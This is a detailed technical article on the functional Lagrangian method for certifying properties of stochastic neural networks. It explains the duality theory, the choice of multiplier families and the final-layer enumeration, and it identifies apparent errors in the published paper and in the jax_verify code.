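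λ⋆ₖ is what control theory and dynamic programming call a value function. It gives the expected result from each intermediate state onwards. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) had already made this connection for deterministic networks in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. They describe ordinary Lagrange multipliers as the weights of the nodes in a value function, passed backwards through a "dual network" with a structure similar to the original. They also compare the multipliers to shadow prices, which in economics measure how much the best attainable result would change if a constraint were slightly relaxed. A functional multiplier can represent the value function itself, while a linear one can only approximate it by a weighted sum of activations.

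In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) derived the same backward recursion for Bayesian networks without using Lagrange multipliers. They treat a network as a random process that evolves from layer to layer, define value functions by the recursion, and prove by induction that the last one computed equals the network's expected score as a function of its input. Their proof also assumes independent layers, but they note that the recursion extends to correlated layers if it also averages over the correlated weights. Their verifier bounds the value functions directly, so it doesn't have to search for multipliers.

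Multipliers close to λ⋆ give a bound close to OPT. If each λₖ stays within εₖ of λ⋆ₖ everywhere on Xₖ, then g(λ) exceeds OPT by at most 2(ε₁ + … + εₙ), because each multiplier appears in two layer problems and its error can add up to εₖ to each. With two multipliers, each accurate to within 0.01, the dual bound is at most 0.04 too high. A sufficiently rich family of functions can therefore bring the bound as close to OPT as desired, though for a fixed accuracy per layer the upper limit on the gap grows with depth.

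The exact multipliers are also not unique. Adding a constant to λₖ raises the optimal value of one layer's problem and lowers that of the next by the same amount, so the bound does not change.

### Why exactness gives no fast algorithm

Theorem 1 shows that exact multipliers exist and gives a formula for them, but using the formula is as hard as solving the original problem. λ⋆ reduces the other layer problems to zero, which leaves the input problem of maximising the expected score of the entire network. Berrada and colleagues point out that verification is NP-hard, so computing g(λ⋆) is intractable in general.

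For a random network, evaluating λ⋆ at even one activation can be infeasible because it requires averaging over all the later random weights. A single dropout layer with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of missing units, and there is generally no shortcut for averaging a nonlinear function of the outputs over these patterns. Running the network many times gives an estimate of the average, but the estimate may be too low. Berrada and colleagues note that a bound based on samples would hold only with some probability, and they leave that approach to future work.

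The functional Lagrangian paper's abstract nevertheless says that the optimal choice of multipliers leads to sound and complete verification. This is true of the framework as a whole, but a program that searches a restricted family of multipliers is still incomplete, because the family may contain no adequate multipliers or the search may miss them.

The function g is convex in λ because, for fixed activations and a fixed input distribution, the objective of every layer problem is affine in the multipliers, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. If λ depends linearly on the parameters of its family, every local minimum of the outer search is therefore global. The inner maximisations over activations can still be hard, and richer families usually make them harder. Which families are tractable depends on the type of layer and the averages it requires.

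### Requirements that are not averages

The bound is sound for any ψ, because the last bracket in the proof becomes ψ(pₙ) − E[λₙ(xₙ)] and the output problem maximises it over all distributions on Xₙ. But the proof of exactness covers only specifications that are expected values, and for some other specifications no multipliers give the exact answer.

The earlier classifier returns logits of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, so each draw is 98.2% confident but the average is 50%. If a single specification covers both labels, with ψ equal to the larger of the two averaged probabilities, then OPT is 0.5. The output problem, however, allows a point mass on either pair of logits, so its maximum is at least 0.982 − λₙ(4, 0) and at least 0.982 − λₙ(0, 4), and therefore at least 0.982 minus the average of λₙ over the two pairs. By the telescoping argument, the remaining layer problems add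 at least this average back, so the dual bound is at least 0.982 for any choice of multipliers.

Writing a separate specification for each label avoids the problem. The averaged probability of one label is an expected value, and the softmax value of that label is an exact multiplier at the output, giving a bound of 0.5. The OOD specifications already have this form, and the restriction doesn't affect the other published requirements either. It would matter for a requirement that the averaged prediction have high entropy, because each draw in this example has low entropy even though their average has maximum entropy.

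### The one-dimensional example, corrected

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a problem in two random variables. X₀ has mean 0, variance 1 and values between −1 and 1, and is otherwise unknown. Given X₀, the variable X₁ follows a normal distribution with mean X₀² and variance 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1. The task is to find an upper bound on the expected value of exp(−X₁). The range of X₁ alone gives a bound of 1. The paper reports that a linear multiplier lowers the bound to about 0.37, but this figure is wrong.

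X₀² never exceeds 1 and must average 1, so it always equals 1. The conditions on X₀ therefore allow only one distribution in P₀, in which X₀ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₁ always follows the same normal curve, centred on 1 and cut off at 0 and 1.

For a linear multiplier λ(x) = θx, Theorem 1 gives

OPT ≤ max over x in [0, 1] of (exp(−x) − θx) + θE[X₁].

The paper then replaces E[X₁] with the average of X₀², which is 1. But truncation removes the half of the original curve above 1 and only a smaller part below 0, so the mean of what remains is 0.540. With the incorrect mean of 1, any slope θ of −0.632 or lower gives exp(−1), or 0.368. This is the smallest value of exp(−x) between 0 and 1, so it is a lower bound on the expected value.

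Taking the stated mean and variance to describe X₁ after truncation does not justify the figure. A variable between 0 and 1 can have mean 1 only if it always equals 1, and then its variance is 0, not 1.

The true expected value has a simple form. The density of X₁ is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2), and multiplying it by exp(−x) gives exp(−½)·exp(−x²/2). Hence

E[exp(−X₁)] = exp(−½) · ∫ exp(−x²/2) dx / ∫ exp(−(x − 1)²/2) dx,

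with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The two curves are mirror images of each other on this range, so the integrals cancel and OPT is exp(−½), or 0.607. The corrected figures here and in the table do not come from the paper; they follow from the standard formulas for a truncated normal distribution, which give E[X₁] = 0.540 and E[X₁²] = 0.371.

| Multiplier λ(x) | Maximum of exp(−x) − λ(x) | E[λ(X₁)] | Bound on E[exp(−X₁)] |
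|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.632x | 1 | −0.341 | 0.659 |
| 1 − 0.943x + 0.320x² | 0 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| exp(−x) | 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The slope θ = −0.632 gives the tightest bound. For any slope, exp(−x) − θx is convex, so its maximum lies at x = 0 or x = 1, and at this slope the two endpoint values are equal. A steeper slope raises the value at x = 1 by more than it lowers θE[X₁]. A shallower slope makes θE[X₁] less negative without lowering the maximum.

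The quadratic multiplier lies on or above exp(−x) over the whole range and touches it at 0. Its layer problem therefore adds zero to the bound, which is just the average of the quadratic. Using E[X₁²] as well as E[X₁] removes about 94% of the gap left by the linear multiplier. The last row uses the optimal multiplier from Theorem 1, whose average is the quantity being bounded.

The theorem still holds after the correction, and a linear multiplier still improves on the range, though by much less than the paper reports. The mistake also shows that soundness depends on correct averages as well as correct maxima. A verifier that made the same substitution would certify the false claim that E[exp(−X₁)] stays below 0.5.

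With a variance of 1, the example does not test the search over an unknown input distribution. If the variance of X₀ is lowered to ½, X₀² can vary between 0 and 1 as long as it averages ½. The optimal multiplier gives a bound of 0.631 for this family of distributions. An adversary who could choose any value of X₀ would pick 0 and reach 0.656.

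## Families of multipliers and what each can see

A program cannot search over all functions, so it needs a family of multipliers with a limited number of parameters. It must be able to compute the average of each multiplier λ in the family over the random weights. Berrada and colleagues give formulas for multipliers built from a linear term qᵀx, a quadratic term ½xᵀQx and a multiple of exp(γᵀx).

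The family of multipliers λ determines which mismatches between distributions the dual can penalise, because the penalty is a difference between two averages of λ. If λ is linear, the penalty is zero whenever the two distributions have the same mean. If λ is quadratic, the penalty also depends on variances and covariances, and if λ is exponential, it depends on the whole shape of each distribution.

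For example, let y be the sum of 100 independent random weights, each equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. Then y has mean 0 and variance 1, and lies between −10 and 10. Suppose the requirement limits the probability that y is 5 or more, so c(y) is 1 when y ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. The dual bound is E[λ(y)] plus the maximum of c(y) − λ(y) over the range of y.

| Family | Multiplier λ(y) | E[λ(y)] | Maximum of c(y) − λ(y) | Bound on the probability |
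|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y/15 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic | (5y + 1)²/676 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Exponential | exp(5y − 25) | 0.000002 | 0 | 0.000002 |

The true probability is about 0.0000003. The linear and quadratic multipliers in the table are the best of their families. The inequalities of Markov, Chebyshev (one-sided) and Chernoff give the same three bounds.

### Linear multipliers

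To keep the averages simple, Berrada and colleagues divide the network just before each activation function. A layer then takes x, applies the activation function s to each entry, and multiplies by the random weights:

y = W s(x) + b.

With λₖ(x) = θₖᵀx, the average of the next multiplier is θₖ₊₁ᵀ(E[W] s(x) + E[b]), so the layer's objective is

Gₖ(x) = θₖ₊₁ᵀE[b] + Σᵢ (aᵢ s(xᵢ) − θₖᵢ xᵢ), where a = E[W]ᵀθₖ₊₁.

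Apart from the activation bounds, the random weights enter only through their means. If the layer ended with the activation function instead, their means would not be enough, because the mean of relu(Wx + b) depends on the whole distribution of Wx + b.

Each unit has its own term in the sum, so the maximisation splits into one problem per unit. For a ReLU unit, the maximum lies at the lower activation bound, the upper bound or zero. For a sigmoid unit σ, an interior maximum must satisfy σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = θₖᵢ/aᵢ, which has at most two solutions, so with the two bounds there are at most four points to check. Dvijotham and colleagues derived these closed forms for deterministic networks in 2018. The final layer problem needs its own algorithm when the penalty contains a softmax.

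A single dropout unit shows how using means can tighten the bound. An adversary picks x between 1 and 2, and the unit outputs y = x with probability 0.8 and y = 0 otherwise. E[y] must be at least 0.5, so the penalty is c(y) = 0.5 − y. A verifier that assumes the worst dropout mask gets y = 0 and a penalty of 0.5, so it cannot certify the requirement. With λ(y) = −y, the input problem is to maximise −0.8x, which gives −0.8 at x = 1. The output problem is to maximise 0.5 − y + y, which is always 0.5. The two values sum to a dual bound of −0.3, which proves that E[y] is at least 0.8, its exact minimum.

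Using only means also limits how tight the bound can be. The mean network is the deterministic network in which every weight equals its average. With linear multipliers, the dual bound is at least the mean network's score on any permitted input. This follows from the telescoping argument behind weak duality. If λₖ₊₁ is linear, its average over the random next activation equals its value at the mean network's next activation. So if we evaluate each layer's objective at the mean network's activations, the multipliers cancel and the objectives add up to the mean network's score. These activations stay inside the activation bounds, because an average of values in a box is also in the box. Each objective is therefore at most its layer's maximum, and the dual bound is the sum of those maxima.

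Linear multipliers therefore cannot prove that a stochastic network's confidence is lower than its mean network's. Suppose a classifier has logits y and 0, where y is equally likely to be 8 or −4. Disagreement between draws lowers the averaged confidence in the first label to 0.51, but the mean network has a logit of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. That disagreement does not affect what linear multipliers can prove, so none can prove a bound below 0.88. For dropout, the mean network is the network with dropout switched off at prediction time and the usual rescaling applied.

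If the network is deterministic and the penalty is linear in the logits, the linear family reproduces the 2018 dual exactly. Berrada and colleagues show this by treating each weight matrix and each activation function as a separate layer, so that their multipliers match the two sets in the 2018 method. Merging each activation function with the weights that follow it leaves the best bound unchanged, because with separate layers the best multiplier after the activation function is Wᵀθₖ₊₁, which makes the weight layer's objective constant. For ReLU networks, the best linear multipliers therefore give the same bound as Ehlers's linear program. Unlike the 2018 method, the 2021 method with linear multipliers can average over random weights and handle penalties such as the softmax.

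### Quadratic multipliers

A multiplier λ(y) = qᵀy + ½yᵀQy, with Q symmetric, has the average

E[λ(y)] = qᵀm + ½mᵀQm + ½ trace(Q Cov(y)),

where m = E[W] s(x) + E[b] is the mean of y and Cov(y) is its covariance matrix. If all weights and biases are independent, the covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries

Var(yᵢ) = Σⱼ Var(Wᵢⱼ) s(xⱼ)² + Var(bᵢ).

For a Gaussian weight, Var(Wᵢⱼ) is the square of its standard deviation. For a weight that equals Mᵢⱼ with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is Mᵢⱼ² p(1 − p).

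The published appendix omits some of these squares. Its Gaussian formula has s(xⱼ) instead of s(xⱼ)², and its dropout formula leaves both Mᵢⱼ and s(xⱼ) unsquared. If a weight of 3 is kept with probability 0.8 and multiplies an activation of 2, the output is 6 or 0 with variance 5.76, but the printed formula gives 0.96. An average that is too low can make a certificate invalid. The mistake does not affect the published results, because none of the experiments used quadratic multipliers.

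The dropout formula has a further problem even with the squares restored. Dropout removes a whole unit, so all the weights that leave the unit vanish together and are not independent. The covariance between two outputs i and l is then

Cov(yᵢ, yₗ) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ Mₗⱼ p(1 − p) s(xⱼ)².

The appendix assumes independent weights, so it leaves out these covariances. If a unit with an activation of 1 feeds two outputs with weights of 1 and is kept half of the time, the sum of the outputs is 2 or 0. Its variance is 1, but the independence assumption gives 0.5. Linear multipliers avoid this problem because they depend only on the means.

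Quadratic multipliers use the variance as well as the mean, so they can prove bounds that linear multipliers miss. In the example where the logit y is 8 or −4, the mean is 2 and the variance is 36. No other distribution between −4 and 8 has this mean and variance, so a quadratic multiplier can prove the exact confidence of 0.51. One is the straight line through the softmax curve at the two endpoints plus 0.03(y + 4)(8 − y). The added term is zero at both possible values of y, so it does not change the average, and it raises the multiplier above the softmax curve everywhere between them.

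With more units, the layer problem becomes hard. Its objective contains products of different units' activations, so it no longer splits into one maximisation per unit. Maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, even without an activation function.

One way to bound such a problem is the semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed for ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The 2020 verifier is based on it. The relaxation puts the number 1 and all the activations in a vector v, and all the products of v's entries in the matrix P = vvᵀ. The equation that defines a ReLU unit, z(z − x) = 0, is quadratic in the activations but linear in P. The only difficult condition is that P have the form vvᵀ. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that P be positive semidefinite,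 meaning that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u. The matrix of means and second moments of any probability distribution also satisfies this condition, so the relaxation admits mixtures of runs as well as single runs.

Berrada and colleagues prove that quadratic multipliers can reproduce this bound. They give each pair of neighbouring layers its own matrix P and require neighbouring matrices to match on the layer they share. The vector q is the multiplier for matching the means, and the matrix Q is the one for matching the second moments. Raghunathan and colleagues used a single large matrix, but a theorem on completing partly specified matrices shows that the smaller, overlapping ones give the same optimum.

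The equivalence holds for deterministic ReLU networks when the penalty is linear in the logits, the output multiplier is linear and the other multipliers are quadratic. It also requires the verifier to bound each layer problem with the semidefinite relaxation. Solving the layer problems exactly would give a bound at least as tight.

The relaxation can make the quadratic family worse than the linear one, even though every linear multiplier is a quadratic multiplier with Q = 0. For a single ReLU unit whose input lies between −1 and 2, the linear program allows outputs up to 0.67 when the input is 0, while the semidefinite program allows up to 0.71. The layer problems for the linear family are solved exactly, so that step doesn't loosen the bound.

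With several units, the semidefinite program usually gives a tighter bound than the linear program because it restricts their activations jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this by maximising relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2, the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the linear bound is 3. For a layer with n inputs, n hidden units and random weights of 1 and −1, they prove that the linear bound grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n^1.5, with high probability.

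They also compared the two relaxations on a four-layer, fully connected MNIST network trained to resist attacks. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the semidefinite program certified 82% of 1,000 test images, and the linear program certified none. An attack caused errors on 9% of the images. On a four-core processor, the semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes per image and the linear one about 5. According to Dathathri and colleagues, the running time of standard semidefinite solvers grows with the sixth power of the number of activations.

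### Exponential multipliers and sub-Gaussian noise

The average of exp(tω) over a random variable ω, as a function of t, is the moment generating function of ω. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(tω)] = 1 + tE[ω] + t²E[ω²]/2 + t³E[ω³]/6 + …,

so this one function contains the mean, the variance and all higher moments.

The average of exp(γᵀy) over random weights also has a formula. For independent Gaussian weights and biases, γᵀy is Gaussian, and the average is exp(γᵀm + ½ Σᵢ γᵢ² Var(yᵢ)). For dropout, the average is a product with one factor per unit, because the units drop out independently. In their experiments, however, Berrada and colleagues used exponential multipliers only for deterministic networks with random inputs μ + ω, where μ is the clean image and ω is noise from an uncertain family.

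For such a family, the verifier needs a bound on the average that holds for every member. The sub-Gaussian condition, E[exp(tωᵢ)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t, provides this bound for exponential multipliers. The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so no noise in the family gives a larger average than that Gaussian does.

Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper applies this to λ₁(x) = αᵀx + exp(γᵀx + κ), where x = w(μ + ω) + b is the first layer's output before the activation function. Deriving the bound on the input problem takes four steps.

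1. The noise has mean zero, so the linear part averages to αᵀ(wμ + b).
2. The exponent γᵀx + κ equals γᵀ(wμ + b) + κ plus the noise term (wᵀγ)ᵀω. The part without noise is constant and comes out of the average as a factor.
3. The noise is independent across pixels, so the average of exp((wᵀγ)ᵀω) is the product of the averages of exp((wᵀγ)ᵢωᵢ).
4. The sub-Gaussian condition bounds each of these averages by exp((wᵀγ)ᵢ²σ²/2), and their product is at most exp(‖wᵀγ‖²σ²/2).

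The input problem is therefore at most

αᵀ(wμ + b) + exp(‖wᵀγ‖²σ²/2 + γᵀ(wμ + b) + κ).

The published proposition instead gives

αᵀ(wμ + b) + exp(‖wᵀγ‖²σ²/2 + γᵀb + κ),

which lacks the term γᵀwμ in the exponent. The two agree if the clean image is all zeros, but the published bound can be too low whenever γᵀwμ is positive. Take a single pixel with w = γ = μ = 1 and α = b = κ = 0. Without noise, the average of λ₁ is exp(1), or 2.72, while the published bound at σ = 0.1 is 1.005.

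Only the third step uses independence between pixels. Without it, Hölder's inequality still gives a bound, but the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵀγ replaces the vector's Euclidean length. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal weight, this sum is 28 times the length, so the noise term in the exponent becomes 784 times as large. The paper also assumes that all pixels have the same noise distribution, but the derivation does not need this.

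The experiment used σ = 0.1, although its limits on the noise guarantee the condition with σ = 0.04. Using 0.04 in the formula would cover the same family of distributions and make the noise term 6.25 times smaller.

The layer after the input becomes harder. With a linear multiplier λ₂(x) = βᵀx, its problem is to maximise

βᵀ(w₂ s(x) + b₂) − αᵀx − exp(γᵀx + κ)

over the activation bounds, where w₂ and b₂ are the second layer's weights and biases. The exponential depends on all units at once, so the maximisation does not split. Berrada and colleagues bound it with a convex problem that contains an additional multiplier, ζ. The effect is to replace the exponential with one of its tangent lines, which never lie above it:

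exp(u) ≥ ζ(1 + u − log ζ) for every ζ > 0.

With u = γᵀx + κ, the bound on the layer problem becomes

ζ(log ζ − 1 − κ) + βᵀb₂ + Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [(w₂ᵀβ)ᵢ s(xᵢ) − (αᵢ + ζγᵢ)xᵢ].

Each maximisation again involves a single unit and has a closed form, and the whole expression is convex in ζ, so the best tangent line is easy to find. The published version also searches over a vector of multipliers for the activation function, but the best choice of that vector gives the formula above. The published version omits the constant βᵀb₂, which must be added for the bound to be valid.

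The tangent line removes the curvature that made the exponential useful, leaving the ordinary linear layer problem with multiplier α + ζγ in the sum. If A is the exponent in the corrected input bound, the same tangent inequality gives exp(A) ≥ ζ(1 + A − log ζ). Adding the bounds on the two problems cancels the terms in log ζ, and the total is at least the bound from the linear multiplier α + ζγ, plus ζ‖wᵀγ‖²σ²/2. With the corrected formulas, this procedure therefore cannot improve on the best linear multipliers. In the example with the sum of 100 weights, it would raise the exponential bound from 0.000002 to at least 0.67.

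The reported gain from exponential multipliers, from 5.6% to 23.2% in guaranteed AUC, is therefore hard to explain. If the higher figure is valid and comes from the procedure in the paper, linear multipliers could have matched it, and the search over them must have stopped far from their best bound. Otherwise, the code may have solved the second layer's problem more tightly than the paper describes, or the missing term γᵀwμ may have made the exponential bound too low. The published description is not enough to determine which of these happened.

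### Richer families and harder layer problems

If the verifier solves the layer problems exactly, a larger family of multipliers can lower the best possible dual bound but never raise it. Berrada and colleagues describe the choice of family as a trade-off, because multipliers that give tighter bounds also make the layer problems harder to solve or bound.

The difference in computation is very large even for small networks. With linear multipliers, a layer of 128 ReLU units requires checking at most 384 points, three for each unit. If a quadratic multiplier couples the units, an exhaustive search has to consider all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations of active and inactive units. Each combination leaves a quadratic problem that may itself be hard.

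Removing the products between different units from Q helps only partly, because each multiplier appears in two layer problems. In the layer whose activations it takes directly, a diagonal Q adds a separate term for each unit, so the maximisation still splits by unit. In the layer before, the multiplier acts on W s(x) + b. The variance part of its average is still a sum over units, but the squared means contain products between the units that feed the same output. A multiplier that measures spread at one layer therefore usually couples the units of the layer before it.

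Berrada and colleagues used only linear multipliers for the Bayesian and dropout networks. They added an exponential term only in the experiment with noisy inputs, and only to the first multiplier.

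## Solving the layer problems and issuing a valid certificate

After choosing a family of multipliers, a verifier still has to find good parameters for them, written θ below. Berrada and colleagues search for θ and certify the result with a single procedure, their Algorithm 1:

1. Start from an initial θ.
2. Maximise each layer's objective at the current θ. The layer problems do not depend on one another, so a computer can solve them in parallel.
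3. Add up the gradients of the layer maxima with respect to θ.
4. Move θ a small step against this total gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Compute the dual bound at the final θ exactly, or compute an upper bound on it.

Step 3 needs no further optimisation because the gradient of a layer's maximum is the gradient of its objective with the maximising activations held fixed. For linear multipliers, the gradient with respect to θₖ is the mean activation produced by the previous layer's maximiser, minus the maximiser of layer k's problem. A step against this gradient lowers the objective at these two mismatched activations.

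In the earlier network, which computes relu(a₁) − relu(a₂) from two copies of x, the penalty terms are θ₁(x − a₁) and θ₂(x − a₂). The gradient with respect to (θ₁, θ₂) is therefore (x − a₁, x − a₂), evaluated at the current maximisers.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Dual bound | Maximisers x, a₁, a₂ | Gradient | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1, −1, 0 | (2, 1) | ½ |
| 1 | −½ | 1.5 | 1, −1, 0 | (2, 1) | ¼ |
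| ½ | −¾ | 0.75 | −1, −1, 0 | (0, −1) | ¼ |
| ½ | −½ | 0.5 | | | |

Three steps reach ½, the lowest bound that linear multipliers can give here. In the third row, a₁ = 1 ties with a₁ = −1 for the maximum. Choosing a₁ = 1 would give the gradient (−2, −1), and a step of the same size would then raise the bound from 0.75 to 1.5. The best multipliers for ReLU networks usually lie at such ties, so the step size has to shrink during the search.

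Berrada and colleagues used Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter, and lowered its learning rate in stages.

| Experiment | Steps on θ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, random weights | 1,000 | 0.001, divided by 10 every 250 steps |
| Classification, random weights | 3,000 | 0.001, divided by 10 every 1,000 steps |
| OOD detection, noisy inputs | 100,000 | 0.0001, divided by 10 after 60,000 and again after 80,000 steps |

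With linear multipliers, every layer problem except the last has a closed-form solution. The last one contains the softmax, so it needs an inner search at each update of θ.

### The final layer and its local maxima

Let d be the number of classes, xᵢ the logit of label i and sᵢ its softmax probability. With a linear multiplier, the final layer problem is to maximise

c₁s₁ + … + c_d s_d − (θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d)

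with each xᵢ between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Here θ₁, …, θ_d are the slopes of the last multiplier. For OOD detection, c is 1 for the label whose confidence the verifier wants to bound and 0 for the others. For classification, it is 1 for a wrong label, −1 for the correct one and 0 elsewhere.

This objective can have several local maxima, even with two classes. If the second logit is fixed at 0, the first logit t ranges from −2 to 2, and its slope is 0.2, then the objective is σ(t) − 0.2t, where σ is the logistic function. As t increases, the objective falls until t = −0.96, rises until t = 0.96 and then falls again. Gradient ascent from any point below −0.96 moves left and stops at t = −2, where the value is 0.519. The global maximum is 0.531, at t = 0.96.

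For OOD detection with random weights, Berrada and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps of Adam on the logits from each of two starting points and kept the better result. The first starting point ignores the multiplier and sets the chosen label's logit to its upper limit and all the others to their lower limits. The second ignores the softmax and sets each logit to the limit that maximises the linear part. In the two-class example, these are t = 2 and t = −2. Ascent from t = 2 reaches the true maximum, but with more classes neither starting point is guaranteed to lead to it.

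For classification, they used a heavier search. It began with 600 iterations of the Square attack, a random search that needs no gradients, from 300 random starting points. They then refined the best result with 100 steps of gradient ascent.

### Approximate maxima in the search, rigorous ones in the certificate

While θ is still changing, the inner search can miss the maximum without invalidating the final bound. Every θ gives a valid dual bound, so the error can only lead to a worse θ and thus a looser bound in the final evaluation.

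In that final evaluation, the same error can lead the verifier to certify a false property. Suppose the network's logit t is always 0.9624, but the activation bounds only place it between −2 and 2. The confidence is then always 0.7236. With the multiplier 0.2t, the earlier layers contribute 0.2 × 0.9624 = 0.1925, and the final layer should contribute 0.5311. These sum to 0.7236, so the bound is exact. If the verifier uses the local maximum of 0.5192 for the final layer, it computes a bound of 0.7117 and falsely certifies that the confidence stays below 0.72.

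The outer search also makes such errors more likely because it minimises the computed bound, and so tends towards values of θ at which the inner search underestimates the maximum. A low computed bound during the search may therefore mean that the inner search failed, rather than that θ is good.

Berrada and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent on the final layer during the search, then switch to an exact method for the certificate. According to jax_verify's documentation, *SDP Verification*, the semidefinite verifier from 2020 treats its eigenvalues the same way by default.

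### Enumerating the cases

The exact method maximises the objective over a box that gives each logit a lower and an upper limit. At the maximiser, each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them, in which case the derivative of the objective with respect to that logit must be zero. The verifier can therefore go through all 3^d combinations of these states, find the points where the derivatives for the logits between their limits are zero, and keep the feasible point with the highest objective value.

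The softmax makes those points easy to find. Let V be the value of c₁s₁ + … + c_d s_d. The derivative of V with respect to xᵢ is sᵢ(cᵢ − V), so at a stationary point every free logit satisfies

sᵢ = θᵢ/(cᵢ − V).

Once V is known, so are all the free probabilities. To find V, let B be the sum of exp(xⱼ) over the fixed logits, D the sum of cⱼ exp(xⱼ) over the same logits, and r = D/B. The fixed labels share the probability that the free ones leave over, and r is their average coefficient. Hence

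V = Σ cᵢsᵢ + r(1 − Σ sᵢ),

where both sums run over the free labels. Substituting the formula for sᵢ gives an equation in V alone:

V − r = Σ (cᵢ − r)θᵢ/(cᵢ − V).

Multiplying out the denominators turns this into a polynomial. With n free logits its degree is at most n + 1, so each case has at most n + 1 candidates for V. For each real root, the verifier

- computes the free probabilities sᵢ, and discards the root unless all are positive and their sum is below 1;
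- recovers the logits from xᵢ = log(B sᵢ/(1 − Σ sᵢ));
- discards the point if any logit is outside its limits, and otherwise evaluates the objective there.

If all logits are free, B is zero and the formulas do not apply. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, and at any stationary point in this case, the slopes θᵢ add up to zero. Shifting all the logits equally from such a point therefore leaves the objective unchanged, so the verifier can shift them until one reaches a limit, where another case covers the resulting point.

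In the two-class example, the second logit is fixed at 0, so r = 0 and the equation for a free t becomes V(1 − V) = 0.2.

| State of t | V | t | σ(t) − 0.2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.119 | −2 | 0.519 |
| Upper limit | 0.881 | 2 | 0.481 |
| Free, smaller root | 0.276 | −0.96 | 0.469 |
| Free, larger root | 0.724 | 0.96 | 0.531 |

The largest value in the last column is the global maximum, so it is safe to use in a certificate.

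The published equation for V has cᵢ(1 − r) where the derivation gives cᵢ − r. The two agree when r = 0, as in this example, but not in general. Suppose the label's own logit is fixed at 0 and the other logit is free between −2 and 2, with a slope of −0.2. This problem mirrors the previous one, so the maximum is again 0.531. But r is now 1, and the published equation leads to a logit of −1.39 and a reported maximum of 0.523, which is too low.

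### The cost of more classes

Proposition 2 of the 2021 paper gives a running time proportional to 3^d, where d is the number of labels. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten labels, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. Berrada and colleagues report that a cluster of processors can work through these in parallel in milliseconds. They also point out that the running time does not grow with the size of the network or the image. Enumerating the cases at every step of a 1,000-step search would still mean about 59 million cases for each label of each image, which is one reason to do it only for the certificate.

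A hundred classes would mean about 5 × 10⁴⁷ cases, far too many for any computer. A verifier could compute an upper bound on the final maximum instead of solving for it exactly.

For the confidence in a single label, it can also avoid most of the cases, although Berrada and colleagues do not describe this shortcut. The other logits affect the confidence only through the sum of their exponentials. If such a logit has a slope θⱼ of zero or more, it belongs at its lower limit, because raising it lowers the confidence and cannot raise the linear part. For the logits with negative slopes, the best choice at any given sum of exponentials is

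xⱼ = log(−θⱼ/ν), clipped to the limits lⱼ and uⱼ,

with the same number ν for all of them. As ν increases, each of these logits goes from its upper limit through the free range to its lower limit. There are at most d − 1 of them, so at most 2d − 1 combinations of their states can occur. With three states for the label's own logit, that leaves no more than 6d − 3 cases, or 57 for ten classes and 597 for a hundred.

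The shortcut does not work for the classification requirement. The requirement's penalty, sⱼ − sᵢ, is negative when the correct label has the higher score, and a larger sum of exponentials then raises the penalty instead of lowering it.

### The public code

The method's code is in the *jax_verify* library, which is written in JAX, Google's system for fast numerical computing in Python. The library's README lists nine verification methods, including interval arithmetic and Ehlers's linear program. The functional Lagrangian has its own directory and run script. DeepMind's published script handles one image and one target label at a time. It computes activation bounds, runs the search, repeats the computation in evaluation mode, and attacks the network to obtain a lower bound for comparison.

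The configuration files set one solver for the final layer during the search and another for the evaluation. For networks with random weights, they also turn off an option called `use_best`, with the comment that projected gradient ascent "may be overly optimistic". The option apparently keeps the multipliers that gave the lowest bound so far, but the inner search may have underestimated that bound.

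The code runs the Square attack for 10,000 iterations instead of the paper's 600, and starts the gradient search on the final layer from four points instead of the paper's two. Both changes affect only the search.

The enumeration has a more serious problem. In the 2023 version of the code, DeepMind's routine for OOD detection solves a quadratic equation in each case, which is enough when only one label has a nonzero coefficient. But the routine uses the condition `idx > 0` to test whether the label is among the free logits. Python counts from zero, so the condition fails when the label is the first free logit, and the routine then treats the label as fixed. Tracing the routine by hand on the two-class example, without running the code, gives 0.519 instead of 0.531.

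For the first of ten labels, the routine mishandles every case in which the label's logit is free. For the tenth, it mishandles only the 2.6% of such cases in which the other nine logits are all at their limits. Because the routine returns the value at the best point it visits, missing a case can make the reported bound too low but never too high. It is unknown how often this changes a certificate, or whether the 2021 experiments used the same code. The classification experiments use a different routine.

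The code also rules out some explanations for the large gain reported for exponential multipliers on noisy inputs. It includes both terms missing from the published formulas, γᵀwμ and βᵀb₂, and it uses the paper's tangent line rather than a tighter method. It multiplies σ = 0.1 by the noise limit of 0.04, so its effective sub-Gaussian parameter is 0.004, which is too small for the noise family in the paper. The bound is still valid despite this error, because the tangent-line procedure never gives a value below a linear multiplier's bound, which requires only zero-mean noise.

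If the runs used this code, one possible explanation besides the missed cases in the final layer is that the search over linear multipliers stopped too early. Another is that the linear runs used the library's standard solver for the input layer, which assumes the worst noise within the limits and ignores the noise's mean. However, Berrada and colleagues state that their linear method did use the mean.

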